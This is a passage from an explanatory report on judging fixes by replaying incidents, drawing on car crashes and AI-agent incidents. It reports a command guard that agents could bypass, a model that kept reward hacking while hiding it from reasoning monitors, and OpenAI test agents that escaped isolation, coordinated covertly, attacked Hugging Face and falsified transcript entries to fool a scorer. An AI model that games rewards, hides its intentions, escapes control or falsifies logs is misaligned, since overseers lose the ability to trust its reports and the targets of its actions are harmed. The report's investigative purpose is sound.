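These formulas also assume that the runs are independent. Some driving software does the same thing each time it receives the same recording, so 300 runs provide no more information than one. To learn more, engineers have to change the situation.

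### Fixes that only work on the incident

A fix can easily end up tuned to the incident, because its developers usually keep changing it until the replay passes. Rerunning the same incident can't reveal this, because such a fix passes every time. The guard against the reset command in Hassanzadeh Aliabadi's study had this flaw. It looked for the word "reset" directly after the program name, "git", so the same destructive command got through if an agent put an option between the two.

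*Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that revise their own *harness*, meaning the instructions, tools and checks around a model. Averaged across three models, the agents solved 67.6% of 89 computer tasks in a single try with the original harness. They solved 69.7% after several rounds of revising the harness based on results from those same tasks. With the original harness and five tries per task, they solved 82.0%, counting a task as solved if any try passed its tests. A developer who tries five versions of a fix and keeps the one that passes can therefore easily mistake the benefit of five tries for the benefit of the fix. The improvement from revising the harness also carried over poorly to tasks that had not been used in the revision.

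A fix is best judged on cases that its makers didn't use to develop it. *HarnessCompass* (2026), which presents a method for revising harnesses automatically, tuned on 50 tasks and judged the result on 450 others. *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (2026) cites earlier studies in which the gains from such tuning shrank markedly or vanished on new tasks.

An incident supplies only one case, so someone has to construct the others. A *held-out variant* is an altered version of the incident that the developer did not use when making the fix. It should keep the cause of the failure but change details that shouldn't matter. For the Tempe crash, the pedestrian could walk faster, come from the other side or push a shopping cart. For an agent that used a stolen password, the variant could offer it an access key in a different place. A developer who knows how the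 fix works may unconsciously choose variants it can handle, so it is better if an outsider writes them and the developer freezes the patched version before seeing any.

Each variant also needs its own control replay. Once the developer has changed the fix in response to a variant's results, that variant has become part of the tuning, and the next version of the fix needs new variants.

### How much one success should change an investigator's mind

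Suppose an investigator initially thinks a fix has a 50% chance of working on incidents of this kind. She judges that a working fix would have a 95% chance of passing the developer's replay, and that an ineffective one would have a 50% chance of passing through luck or tuning. If the fix passes, the probability that it works rises to 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.50), or about 66%.

Now suppose the test uses held-out variants. These are harder, so a working fix passes 90% of the time and a bad one passes 10% of the time. A success then raises her belief that the fix works from 50% to 90%. The numbers are invented, but the two results differ almost entirely because a bad fix is less likely to pass the second test. An investigator who began at 20% would reach 32% after a success on the first test, or 69% after a success on the second.

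A control replay of the original version can be used to estimate the chance that a fix with no effect would pass, since such a fix passes a single run as often as the original does. If the original fails half the time, a useless fix has a 50% chance of passing once, but only a 3% chance of passing five times in a row. If the original never fails in the replay, a useless fix always passes, so a pass is not evidence that the fix works. Extra runs only rule out luck. A fix tuned to the incident would pass all of them, so it also needs to be tested on variants of the incident.

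Her calculation changes again if the developer chooses which replays to report. Engineers can vary the starting point, the traffic model or the sampling settings, and each choice gives the fix another chance to pass. Suppose a developer runs five replays, each as informative as the first one above and independent of the others, and reports only that one of them succeeded. A fix that doesn't work has a 97% chance of passing at least one of the five (1 − 0.5⁵), and a working fix is almost certain to, so the report should raise her belief only from 50% to 51%. If the developer had reported all five and all had succeeded, her belief would have risen to 96%.

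Developers can also bias a result by leaving out runs that seem not to count. Canale and Soulis gave a score of zero whenever a model used up its allowance of text before answering. Gemini 3.8 Flash did this on seven of the 62 failures and came fourth, with +47.1 points. If they had dropped those seven cases, it would have scored +53.1 and come first. Either rule is defensible, and the researchers disclosed both results, but a company reporting on its own product may not. An investigator should ask for the total number of replays, including crashed, refused and abandoned runs, and for any plan the developer wrote before starting. A list of runs drawn up afterwards is less useful, because by then the developer knows which ones came out well.

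### False alarms on ordinary cases

A car that braked hard for every object near the road would pass any replay of the Tempe crash, but it would brake too often to be usable. Uber built the one-second pause into its original software because it was worried about braking for false alarms. Removing such a pause makes a crash like this one less likely but needless braking more likely. A replay of the crash can show only the benefit, because the danger in that recording was real.

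Needless reactions can outnumber useful ones because ordinary situations are much more common than emergencies. Suppose a fix makes a car brake hard without reason once in 10,000 encounters with pedestrians, and prevents a collision once in 10 million. The car will make 1,000 needless emergency stops for each collision it avoids, and some of those stops may cause rear-end collisions. The same arithmetic applies to a monitor for language-model agents, such as the one OpenAI improved after the July 2026 intrusion. If nearly all its alarms are false, the staff who receive them will probably stop looking closely.

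A developer should therefore run both versions on a large sample of ordinary recordings too. When Canale and Soulis tested models as live supervisors, they included 25 runs that were heading for success. GPT-6 Luna interfered with eight of them and Claude Haiku 5.5 with one. One false alarm in 25 runs is compatible with a true rate of up to about 18%, so a sample this small can identify a bad supervisor but can't establish that one is good. The interference did almost no harm in that simulated office, where the agents usually went on to finish the task, but unnecessary emergency braking on a highway can do much more.

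Hassanzadeh Aliabadi recorded false alarms in real use. A guard meant to block destructive commands also blocked a harmless edit because its text quoted a destructive command, and the same thing happened again weeks later. Another fix, a program that synchronized agents' copies of files every few minutes so that they wouldn't work on outdated ones, caused new failures. It ran while agents were still editing, and some files ended up in conflict. A replay of the original mistake would not have shown either problem, because both arose during other work.

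### Fixes that hide the failure

Some fixes remove the sign that revealed a failure but not the failure itself. This is a particular risk with language models, because developers often detect misbehavior by reading the reasoning a model writes before it acts. If training penalizes reasoning that mentions cheating, the model can avoid the penalty either by not cheating or by cheating without mentioning it.

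Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, described a case at Google in which training had accidentally put this kind of pressure on a model's written reasoning. The failure was reward hacking, in which a model gets a good score through a shortcut instead of doing the task as intended. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During training, words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, but features of its solutions that suggest hacking became 26% more frequent. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% by the end.

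If the total number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start there were 126 at the end, and the number that the reasoning didn't mention roughly quadrupled, from 11 to 46. A developer that searched the reasoning for talk of hacking would still have seen a large improvement.

Google ran a control, which makes the explanation more convincing. In a comparable run where the training process could not see the model's reasoning, the model kept mentioning its shortcuts about as often as before. The evidence still comes from one small training run that was not part of any released model, so other models may hide more or less. But OpenAI's researchers had already found the same pattern. According to thezvi's *The Most Forbidden Technique*, they showed that models under enough pressure learn to keep their intentions out of their written reasoning and go on cheating.

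A control replay doesn't help if the patched version still fails but its reasoning no longer shows the failure. A monitor that reads the reasoning would detect the original version's failure, miss the patched version's, and record a successful fix. It would make the same error on every held-out variant. Engineers have to judge the replay by what the system did, such as which files it changed, which passwords it used and where it sent data. Canale and Soulis graded their agents this way, comparing every refund, to the cent, with the correct one. If a developer used a monitor's verdicts to train the patched version, an investigator should give little weight to that monitor's verdict on the replay.

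## Whether the logs hold enough to replay

Engineers can check a replay against the original system's behavior only if someone recorded that behavior and what the system was responding to. How much the record must include depends on the question. Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says* describes a driver who crashed into a Texas home and killed a 76-year-old woman. The NTSB found that the driver had pressed the accelerator all the way down, which overrode the car's Autopilot. A few seconds of pedal readings can establish that, but running different software through the crash would also require the camera images.

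| System | Enough to show what happened | Also needed to rerun it |
|---|---|---|
| Self-driving car | Speed, steering and braking; who or what was driving; video; the software's label for each nearby object | Raw sensor data from several seconds before the danger appeared; when each reading reached the software; exact versions of the software, maps and sensor settings; how the brakes and road surface behaved |
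| Language-model agent | Instructions; commands and their results; the model's written reasoning; the time of each action | The exact text the model read before each command; the exact model, harness and safety filters; sampling settings and random numbers; the state of every file, account and service it could reach |

Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan make a similar distinction in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025). They list what investigators need after an incident and mark two items as mainly useful for reconstructing it: the system's configuration (such as its version, temperature and random seeds) and access to the model itself. Without the model, an investigator couldn't rerun the incident even with a complete log. Ezell and colleagues also ask developers to record the state of each tool before, during and after the agent used it, such as the contents of a shopping cart. An agent's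 log often lacks this because it contains only what the agent typed and what came back. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) defines activity logs as records of "certain inputs and outputs". These are enough to trace who caused what, but they leave out most of the right-hand column.

### Never recorded, lost, altered or withheld

Information may be missing from a log because nobody recorded it, the system lost it, someone or something altered it, or the company that has it won't hand it over. Each cause calls for a different response.

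Some facts are never recorded. Cruise's log, for example, probably never contained a usable position for the woman underneath its car. Engineers then have to assume a value, and they should repeat the replay across the plausible range, as Volvo did with the pedestrian's walking speed in Tempe. If data were recorded but later lost, a second copy may survive. Altered data can look perfect, so an investigator may need a record made independently to notice the change. A court or regulator can order a company to produce data it has withheld, but only if somebody knows the data exist.

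Companies also delete logs on purpose, to protect privacy and save storage. According to Ezell and colleagues, Anthropic in 2025 kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and for up to two years when it detected a violation of its usage policies. Anthropic and OpenAI offered approved customers agreements under which they normally stored nothing. A failure discovered after five weeks may be impossible to replay, even if nobody did anything wrong. Ezell and colleagues recommend keeping logs longer for agents that handle money or people's accounts, even before anyone reports an incident.

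They also suggest putting redacted logs in incident reports. Redacted logs work for a human reader but may spoil a replay, because the model would receive different text. In Chatzi and colleagues' experiment, changing one character's name was enough to turn a sad story into a happy one. An investigator who wants a rerun needs the original text, even if it is never published.

### How much of the Hugging Face intrusion was on record

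In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to work separately on hacking tests found a way to exchange messages through a shared software server. About 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face. Wijk and colleagues worked from a copy of the agents' message board, which held more than 70,000 messages and files, and from about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' runs.

Wijk and colleagues used the board to estimate how much was missing from the transcripts. They drew 100 messages at random from the board and had an AI agent search the transcripts for the action that wrote each one. It found the exact action for 93. For six more, it identified the agent that wrote the message but not the action, mostly because the transcript ended too early or because a reset of that agent's machine had wiped that part. It could not trace the last one. They concluded that the agents in their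 transcripts were responsible for well over 95% of the board's activity, and that the transcripts captured a bit over 90% of it.

In a sample of 100, finding 93 actions is consistent with a true share of about 86% to 97%, and finding 99 agents is consistent with a true share above about 95%. The sample alone therefore doesn't quite support "well over 95%". A separate estimate, based on how long the resets lasted, put the activity lost to resets at 3% to 4%, which fits the tracing results.

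The method can't detect activity that left nothing on the board. OpenAI estimated that at least 95% of the agents' unsanctioned communication through that server used this board, and some agents also passed files through outside services. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that took part in the attack, did the tracing. Wijk and colleagues checked its work where they could but could not rule out mistakes or deception, and false matches would make the coverage look better than it was.

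Still, the tracing had earlier exposed a much bigger gap. OpenAI first gave the investigators about 285 transcripts, chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. Wijk and colleagues took 15 board messages about the attack and could trace only three to transcripts in that set. OpenAI repeated the test with about 300 messages and put the coverage at roughly 30%. It then supplied a larger set, chosen by a simple search for any run in the tests that had accessed the board. The investigators learned only from this larger set that agents had falsified parts of their transcripts. An investigator should therefore ask how the developer chose the logs it handed over, and check the answer against a second record.

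Coverage of 90% is very good for working out what happened, but much less useful for a replay. Suppose a replay depends on ten actions, and each has an independent 93% chance of being in the transcripts. The chance that all ten are there is 48%.

The gaps may also cover the moments that matter most to a replay. Most transcripts lacked a small amount of activity, partly because of resets, and agents that tampered with their own machines sometimes crashed them. One transcript ends about 22 seconds after the agent first falsified a result, probably because of such a crash. A reset also returned an agent's memory to an earlier state but left its messages on the board. In its reasoning, one agent mentions messages that it had written but did not remember sending. To replay that agent faithfully, engineers would have to know what the reset erased and when.

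### Actions without times

The transcripts gave approximate start and end times for each run but no times for individual actions. OpenAI said it could not reconstruct those times within the available time and computing budget. Wijk and colleagues estimated them from moments when an agent saw the real time, for example by asking the computer for the date, and filled in the times of the actions in between.

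To test the method, they hid known times and estimated them from their neighbors. Across about 139,000 cases, the median error was 12 seconds and 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes, but the worst was about nine hours off. The test favors the method because known times tend to cluster, and estimates are most accurate within clusters. OpenAI also looked up the exact times of 20 actions, and the estimates were within a few minutes of them.

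That is accurate enough for a history of the attack. But the agents wrote more than 70,000 messages and files in about five days, an average of one every six seconds, so an error of 12 seconds could put an action on the wrong side of two messages. If a patched agent reads the board at a different moment, the replay has to show it the messages that were there then. The order of events was occasionally in doubt even for the history. One apparent case of tampering was dated to before the message board was set up, and Wijk and colleagues think the time was wrong, the transcript was out of order, or the event wasn't tampering.

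Even with better logs, they could not have rerun the incident, because they had no access to the internal research model behind about 95% of the agents involved. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the model and that its own researchers couldn't use it either. This is a sensible precaution with a model that has just broken into another company, but it means nobody can run a control replay of the original version until OpenAI restores access.

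### Entries that the agents falsified

In at least 96 transcripts, or over 7%, the agents falsified entries to show a command or result different from the real one. They were trying to fool an automated scorer that they wrongly believed would read their transcripts. Every case that Wijk and colleagues found was a small and obvious test. The researchers think the true number is somewhat higher, because their search missed several cases they knew of and they could not rule out subtler falsification designed to escape notice.

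A few falsified test commands hardly affect the account of what the agents did, but they matter more for a replay. Engineers who rebuild the agent's files by rerunning the recorded commands would run some commands that never ran and omit others that did. The transcripts are still a good record of what the model had read because, according to Wijk and colleagues, the agents saw the same false results that appear there.

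Wijk and colleagues wrote that agents had altered outputs "in our actual transcripts". OpenAI appears to contradict this in its technical report on the incident, where it wrote that none of the manipulation attempts it observed "affected the logs that our graders or monitors ultimately see".

Like OpenAI, Wijk and colleagues found no agent that had succeeded in changing an entry already in its transcript. The two accounts differ on false entries made during the run. Both could be true if OpenAI's graders and monitors read a different log from the one it gave the investigators, if OpenAI had not observed these 96 cases when it wrote its report, or if it meant that its logs correctly stored whatever the tools returned, even when an agent had falsified it. If the monitors read the same transcripts as the investigators, however, the accounts conflict. Wijk and colleagues guess that a real scorer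 would have used transcripts like theirs, which makes a conflict more likely. But neither document identifies the monitors' logs precisely enough to settle the matter, and Wijk and colleagues published on the same day as OpenAI without having seen its report.

OpenAI could resolve this by showing what the monitor's log contains at the point of a known falsified entry. If the log has the real command, OpenAI's statement holds for that case and engineers have a better record to replay from. Until then, an investigator shouldn't assume that the monitors' information was more accurate than the transcripts.

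The board has a similar weakness. OpenAI copied it on July 20, a day after agents had gained administrative control of the system that ran it and could probably have deleted messages. Wijk and colleagues saw agents try to delete or edit messages but saw none succeed. They think it's unlikely that the board was changed significantly, though they had no transcripts from July 19 to check.

### Data that a company fails to produce

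Outsiders may be unable to tell whether a developer has lost data or withheld it. On April 25, 2019, a Tesla Model S using Autopilot drove through an intersection in Key Largo, Florida, at about 62 mph while its driver reached for a dropped phone. The car killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and severely injured her boyfriend. According to *Tesla said it didn't have key data in a fatal crash*, a Washington Post investigation by Thadani and Siddiqui, the car almost immediately uploaded a "collision snapshot" to Tesla, which included what its cameras had detected. The car received confirmation of the upload and marked its own copy for deletion. In the lawsuit that followed, Tesla said it did not have the data.

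In October 2024, a hacker working with the plaintiffs found the marked data in a copy of the car's Autopilot computer, and confirmation that Tesla had received it. Tesla later said in court that the data had been on its servers all along. According to an order by the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida (2025), Tesla explained that it can search for a snapshot by the car's computer or by the trip, so an indexed snapshot should have been easy to find. At trial, a Tesla manager said that someone had probably deleted or moved the data by accident, but he didn't know how or why, according to Law360. Judge Beth Bloom found insufficient evidence that Tesla had intentionally failed to produce the data, but ordered the company to repay what the plaintiffs had spent on recovering it.

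In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33% liable and responsible for $243 million in damages. Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, as Insurance Journal (2026) reported. Tesla has appealed, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), which filed a brief supporting Tesla in July, lists the case as pending.

The snapshot is also needed to test whether a software update would have prevented the crash. The recovered data show that the car detected a vehicle about 170 feet ahead and a pedestrian at about 116 feet. If it had braked at 7 m/s² from 62 mph on detecting the pedestrian, it would still have hit her at about 37 mph. Braking at the same rate on detecting the vehicle would have reduced the impact speed to about 15 mph. Whether an update would have prevented the crash therefore depends on how much earlier it would have recognized the danger.

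Even a well-meant inspection can damage such evidence. Before the hacker recovered the snapshot, Tesla proposed switching on the Autopilot computer to see what was on it. A forensic engineer for the plaintiffs testified that switching it on starts automatic processes, which can include software updates. An update could have put at risk the snapshot and the original software, which any control replay would need. The plaintiffs' side worked from a copy instead. Outsiders may not always have that option. After an earlier fatal crash, Fortune (2018) reported that only Tesla could read the data stored in its cars. The hacker told Thadani and Siddiqui that he could not extract the same data from a crash today.

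Cruise had the data about the October 2023 dragging and had looked at it. The law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise hired to review its conduct, reported in January 2024 that Cruise staff had meant to show officials the full video in meetings the day after the dragging, rather than describe what happened. Internet trouble probably kept some of the officials from seeing the video clearly, and the staff did not mention the dragging aloud. Cruise also left the dragging out of its written reports. Its two federal penalties were for that omission, not for failing to keep or share the data needed for a rerun.

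An omission like this can mislead an investigator before any replay starts. An official who believed the car had hit the woman and stopped would have asked whether better software could have braked sooner. Cruise could have answered accurately with a replay that ended at the first stop, without revealing the dragging.

### What the rules require companies to record

Many cars carry an event data recorder, which stores readings from just before and during a crash. US rules (49 CFR Part 563) don't require a car to have one, but they specify the data that any recorder must store, including speed, throttle, braking and seat belt use. The long-standing rules require five seconds of speed and pedal data before the crash at two readings per second, so a car going 45 mph moves about 10 meters between readings. A rule that NHTSA issued in December 2024 extends this to 20 seconds at ten readings per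 second for future vehicles. Neither version requires camera images or any data on what the software detected.

Such a recorder might also store nothing when a car hits a pedestrian. The US rule requires a recording only if an airbag or similar device goes off or the car's speed changes by about 5 mph within 0.15 seconds. A 2,000 kg car that hits an 80 kg person at 40 mph loses only about 1.5 mph from the impact itself.

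UN Regulation No. 157, which covers automated lane keeping, requires a separate recorder called the Data Storage System for Automated Driving. It must log when the system switched on or off, asked the driver to take over, began an emergency maneuver or detected a collision, with the time of each event. It must also identify the software version, which a replay needs. These entries can show whether the person or the car was driving, but they don't include the sensor data the software would need to drive the same scene again.

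California law comes closest to what a replay needs. Section 38750 of the state's Vehicle Code requires a self-driving car to save its sensor data from at least the 30 seconds before a collision in a read-only format, and requires the data to be kept for three years. If the data include the raw camera and lidar readings, they are enough for the open-loop part of a replay. The section does not require the manufacturer to keep a working copy of the software or to record when the software received each reading. A recording that stopped at the collision would also have missed the dragging in San Francisco, which happened afterwards.

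For other AI systems, the main law is the EU AI Act. Article 12 requires high-risk systems to record events automatically, so that people can identify risks and monitor how the system works. Under Articles 19 and 26, the companies that provide and use these systems must generally keep the logs they control for at least six months, whereas the hacker in the Tesla case recovered the snapshot five and a half years after the crash. Article 12 also does not specify what most logs must contain, and it does not mention random numbers, model snapshots or the state of outside services.

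These duties were due to apply from August 2, 2026, but the EU has moved to postpone them to December 2, 2027 for uses the act lists as high-risk, and to August 2, 2028 for AI built into certain regulated products. The act leaves most requirements for cars to separate vehicle laws, and it largely exempts research and testing before a system goes on the market. That exemption would probably cover the tests that led to the Hugging Face intrusion.

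After a serious incident, Article 73 of the act forbids the provider of a high-risk system to alter it in a way that could affect later findings about the cause until it has told the authorities. This would help a replay directly because it protects the original version for a while, which none of the recording rules do. But a company that follows every rule described here may still be unable to rerun its own incident, because the rules don't require everything a replay needs.

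### How one missing field can reverse the result

A replay can give the wrong answer even when every entry in the log is accurate. In Pakhomov and Nijkamp's experiment, restored runs went wrong because the snapshots lacked only the position in a random sequence. A replay of a car's log can go wrong in the same way.

Suppose a car is moving at 20 m/s (about 45 mph) when a pedestrian becomes visible 40 meters ahead. The original software takes 0.9 seconds to recognize her, and the patched version recognizes her at once. Both then brake at 7 m/s². The log contains every camera image and the exact time the camera took it, but not the time each image reached the driving software. During the incident, the car's computer was overloaded and the images arrived 0.8 seconds late, but engineers run the replay on a computer with no such delay.

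| Version | Replay without the delay | What happens with the delay |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Hits her at 21 mph | Hits her at 40 mph |
| Patched | Stops 11 meters short | Hits her at 18 mph |

The patched version would also have hit the pedestrian, because the car travels 16 meters during the delay and then needs about 29 meters to stop. The developer would still truthfully report that the original version failed in the replay and the patched version passed, and the control replay seems to confirm that the test is sound.

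An investigator can catch the error by comparing the control replay with the log in more detail. The original car hit her at 40 mph on the day and at 21 mph in the replay, so the replay must be missing something. The original version should not only fail again but also start braking at the same moment and place, and hit at about the same speed. An agent should issue the same commands in the same order, or do so about as often as in live runs.

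Engineers can find such gaps before an incident by replaying ordinary trips or agent runs, picked at random. They run the same version that produced the logs and look for the first point where the replay differs from the recording. If replays of overloaded trips start braking earlier than the recordings show, the log is missing a field that the developer can add.

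## How knowing the outcome distorts judgement

An investigator with a complete log still reads it knowing how the incident ended. Psychologists have found that this knowledge distorts judgement in two ways. *Hindsight bias* is the tendency to think a known outcome was more predictable than it was. *Outcome bias* is the tendency to judge a decision by how it turned out rather than by what the decision-maker knew at the time.

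Suppose engineers estimate a 1-in-1,000 chance that an agent will escape from an isolated test computer. They decide the test is worth the risk, and the agent escapes. A reviewer with hindsight bias thinks the engineers should have seen that the risk was more like 1 in 10. A reviewer with outcome bias accepts that 1 in 1,000 was the right estimate but still thinks worse of the decision because the agent escaped.

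### The founding experiments

The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated hindsight bias in *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (1975, reprinted 2003). He gave Israeli students 150-word accounts of unfamiliar events, such as a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814, and asked them to estimate how likely each of four outcomes had been. One group was told no outcome. Each of four other groups read a final sentence that presented a different outcome as the true one. In all 24 comparisons, students gave an outcome a higher probability if they had been told it happened, by an average of 10.8 percentage points. In one sample, the average estimate for a British victory was 33.8% among students told no outcome and 57.2% among those told the British had won.

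Fischhoff then asked other students to answer as if they had not known the outcome. The average increase was still 9.2 points, and it was 8.7 points when students guessed how people who didn't know the outcome had answered. An investigator therefore can't remove the bias just by deciding to ignore the outcome.

Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, isolated outcome bias by giving people the odds, so that they couldn't learn anything about the risk from the outcome. Twenty undergraduates rated 15 medical decisions on a scale from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a physician went ahead with a heart bypass that would relieve a man's pain and add five years to his life expectancy, although the operation kills 8% of patients. The average rating was 0.85 when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died. Across all pairs of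 cases that differed only in outcome, success raised the rating by an average of 0.70.

Twenty people is a very small sample, but a larger study has replicated the result. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) repeated the bypass case with 692 people, each of whom saw only one ending. Ratings after success and failure differed by 0.77 to 1.1 standard deviations, compared with 0.21 to 0.53 in the original. Even people who said that outcomes should not count rated the decision higher when the operation succeeded.

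An outcome can be fair evidence, though, when the reviewer doesn't know what the decision-maker knew. Suppose an investigator thinks there is a 50% chance that a developer tests carelessly. She believes that a careless developer has a 1% chance of a serious incident each year and a careful one a 0.1% chance. After an incident, she should be about 91% sure that the developer was careless. But once she has read the test records and can see how careful the developer was, she would be wrong to count the incident as further evidence of carelessness. Courts have handled this distinction inconsistently, according to *Hindsight Evidence*, an article in the Columbia Law Review.

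### How large hindsight bias is

Two reviews pooled the early research. *The hindsight bias* (Christensen-Szalanski and Willham, 1991) covered 122 studies, and *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias* (Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues, 2004) covered 95. Two later studies repeated the experiment in which Fischhoff's students tried to ignore the outcome. *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias* (Chen and colleagues, 2021) had 890 participants, and *Hindsight Bias* (Seda and colleagues, 2025) had 431 in Brazil.

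The table gives each effect as d, the gap between the two groups' averages in standard deviations. The last column converts d into a comparison of two people picked at random, one from each group, assuming bell-shaped distributions. With no bias, that figure would be 50%.

| Source | d | Chance that the person who knows the outcome gives it the higher estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Christensen-Szalanski and Willham | 0.35 (converted from a correlation of 0.17) | 60% |
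| Guilbault and colleagues | 0.39 | 61% |
| Chen and colleagues | 0.60 | 66% |
| Seda and colleagues | 0.12 | 53% |

Seda and colleagues, in a preregistered study, found no significant difference in their main tests and got 0.12 only by pooling all the comparisons. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a catalog of replications, lists one successful and two failed replications of Fischhoff's study. The descriptions of the two failures are so similar that they may refer to the same experiment.

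The average may also overstate the bias in incident reviews. Guilbault and colleagues found a weaker bias for real events and case histories than for trivia questions, and a weaker one for good or bad outcomes than for neutral ones. Incident investigators usually study real events with bad outcomes. So hindsight bias probably has a real but modest effect on most people's estimates, and it matters most when a decision depends on whether a probability is above or below some threshold.

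### The experiments closest to a replay

A finding of negligence is a decision of that kind. In *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, Kamin and Rachlinski (1995) played 76 Stanford students a half-hour tape about a new drawbridge. The city could pay $100,000 a year for an operator to watch the bridge in winter, and a flood would cost $1 million, so an operator was worth paying for if the yearly chance of a preventable flood was above 10%.

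In one experiment, 24% of the students who heard the evidence at a planning meeting voted to hire the operator. Other students heard it at a trial, after the city had hired nobody and a flood had damaged a bakery. Of these, 57.7% found the city liable, although the judge told them to use only what the city had known beforehand. A small rise in someone's estimate of the chance of a flood, such as from 8% beforehand to 12% afterwards, can change the verdict. A trial may also make people look for someone to blame, so hindsight bias may not account for the whole gap.

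Professional training doesn't remove these biases. In *When Being Wise After the Event Results in Injustice*, Oeberst and Goeckenjan report hindsight bias in judges' assessments of negligence. In *Effect of outcome on physician judgments of appropriateness of care*, Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991) asked 112 practicing anesthesiologists to review 21 cases in which a patient had come to harm. Each case had a second version, identical except that a temporary injury was made permanent or a permanent one temporary. The share of "appropriate care" ratings fell by 31 percentage points when the injury was made permanent and rose by 28 when it was made temporary.

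Some of that shift may be reasonable, because a case summary omits details and a worse injury may be a sign of worse care. But the shift is very large for identical descriptions. Given the same records, a panel might well call a developer's testing acceptable after a near miss but careless after a death.

Many people will watch a replay as a video, which can strengthen hindsight bias. Roese, Fessel and colleagues (2006), in *The Propensity Effect*, showed people traffic accidents either as computer animations or as text with diagrams. Some saw the crash and then tried to disregard it, while others saw a version that stopped beforehand. Hindsight bias was more than twice as large with animation. But people whose animation stopped just before the crash showed the reverse effect, as they were more likely to say they could see an accident coming than people who had watched it happen. Roese and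 Vohs (2010), in *The Visualization Trap*, add that this reversal disappeared when people paged through still pictures at their own pace.

An investigator who watches a recording up to the last second before impact may therefore feel certain that any competent system would have braked. Roese and Vohs also warn that an animation can hide the guesswork in a reconstruction and make other possibilities seem less likely. Their warning seems to apply to a video of a patched car stopping safely, which shows one run under one set of assumptions, although these experiments did not include such videos. The investigator would do better to read the results of all the runs before watching the video, preferably frame by frame.

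### The simulator flights after the Hudson River landing

A replay can also give the people or software in it knowledge that nobody had on the day. On January 15, 2009, a US Airways Airbus A320 hit a flock of birds after taking off from LaGuardia Airport in New York and lost almost all thrust in both engines. Captain Chesley Sullenberger landed it on the Hudson River, about 8.5 miles from the airport, according to the NTSB's *Loss of Thrust in Both Engines After Encountering a Flock of Birds* (2010). Everyone on board survived.

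Pilots later flew the same emergency in a simulator. HeraldNet's *Safety board weighs lessons from Hudson River ditching* reported that, according to investigation records, an immediate attempt to return to LaGuardia would have succeeded, but only barely. But the simulator pilots had the advantage of turning at once. According to NTSB records quoted by CBS News, the immediate turn did not allow for "the time delay required to recognize the bird strike" and decide what to do.

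Sullenberger had to make that decision without knowing how the next few minutes would go. An airliner gliding at 200 knots covers about a kilometer every ten seconds, possibly away from the runway, and can't regain the height it loses, so a return that barely works with no delay will probably fail with a realistic one. *A final look at Flight 1549* (MPR News, 2010) describes a filing in which Airbus called a return technically feasible but said the pilots had made the right decision. Both can be true, because the decision should be judged by what the crew could know at the time, even if the aircraft could have made it back.

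Outcome bias probably helped Sullenberger. If passengers had drowned, many people might have taken the same simulator flights as proof that he chose wrongly.

An investigator should check a developer's replay for the same kind of foreknowledge. Engineers give the patched version this foreknowledge if they start the replay with the pedestrian already classified, or if they tell an agent which password is stolen. She can also ask how much delay would change the result. By Uber's figures, its replay of the Tempe crash left about two seconds to spare, whereas the return to LaGuardia left almost none.

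### Causes, fixes and warning signs

Knowing the outcome also makes one cause stand out. *Complexity in simulation-based education*, a paper on how medical teams review simulated emergencies, explains that people with hindsight bias emphasize the factors that fit the known outcome and play down those that might have led to a different one. A replay can make this worse because engineers can change the software in it, but not the company's safety rules or the attention of the person behind the wheel, which mattered a great deal in Tempe.

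The developer is also likely to choose a fix aimed at the exact sequence of events. A car that stays stopped in a live lane can be hit again, but once people know about the Cruise dragging, it seems obvious that the car should have stayed where it was. To judge a change to the rule for pulling over, engineers need to look at all the collisions where the rule applies, including those where staying put would have been worse.

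Knowing the outcome also makes warning signs look clearer. Fischhoff asked students to rate, on a seven-point scale, how relevant each sentence in the account was to the war's outcome. One sentence described how British officers had learned caution only after sharp reverses. Students who believed the British had won rated it 5.78, compared with 4.11 among those who believed the Gurkhas had won and 4.28 among those who knew no outcome.

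Engineers who search a log after an incident can easily make the same mistake. Suppose an agent tried to open a blocked website shortly before it did harm. If agents also tried this in 2,000 harmless runs that month, the attempt alone indicated only about a 1-in-2,000 chance of harm. Before an investigator accepts that a developer missed an obvious sign, she needs to know how often the sign appeared and no harm followed.

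These biases can hurt or help the developer. *Older and younger adults' hindsight bias after positive and negative outcomes* distinguishes the impression that an event was bound to happen from the impression that someone could have foreseen it. An investigator who overestimates how foreseeable an incident was will think the developer was more negligent than it was. If she thinks the incident was inevitable, she will have too much confidence in the fix.

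Knowing that an incident happened can make it seem inevitable, which makes a successful replay of the fixed system more convincing than it should be. One clean run of the patched version looks like proof if the original version was certain to fail, but means little if the original usually passes too. Replaying the original version as a control can correct the impression that the incident was inevitable, but it doesn't show what the developer could have foreseen.

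Knowing a result also makes people more confident that it will repeat. In 1977 Slovic and Fischhoff found that people who learned the first result of a scientific experiment thought it more likely to recur than people who only imagined getting it. FORRT's *On the psychology of experimental surprises* records a successful replication with 608 people, which found an effect of 0.40 standard deviations. A developer that has just watched its fix work may similarly see little need for more runs.

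### What reduces the biases

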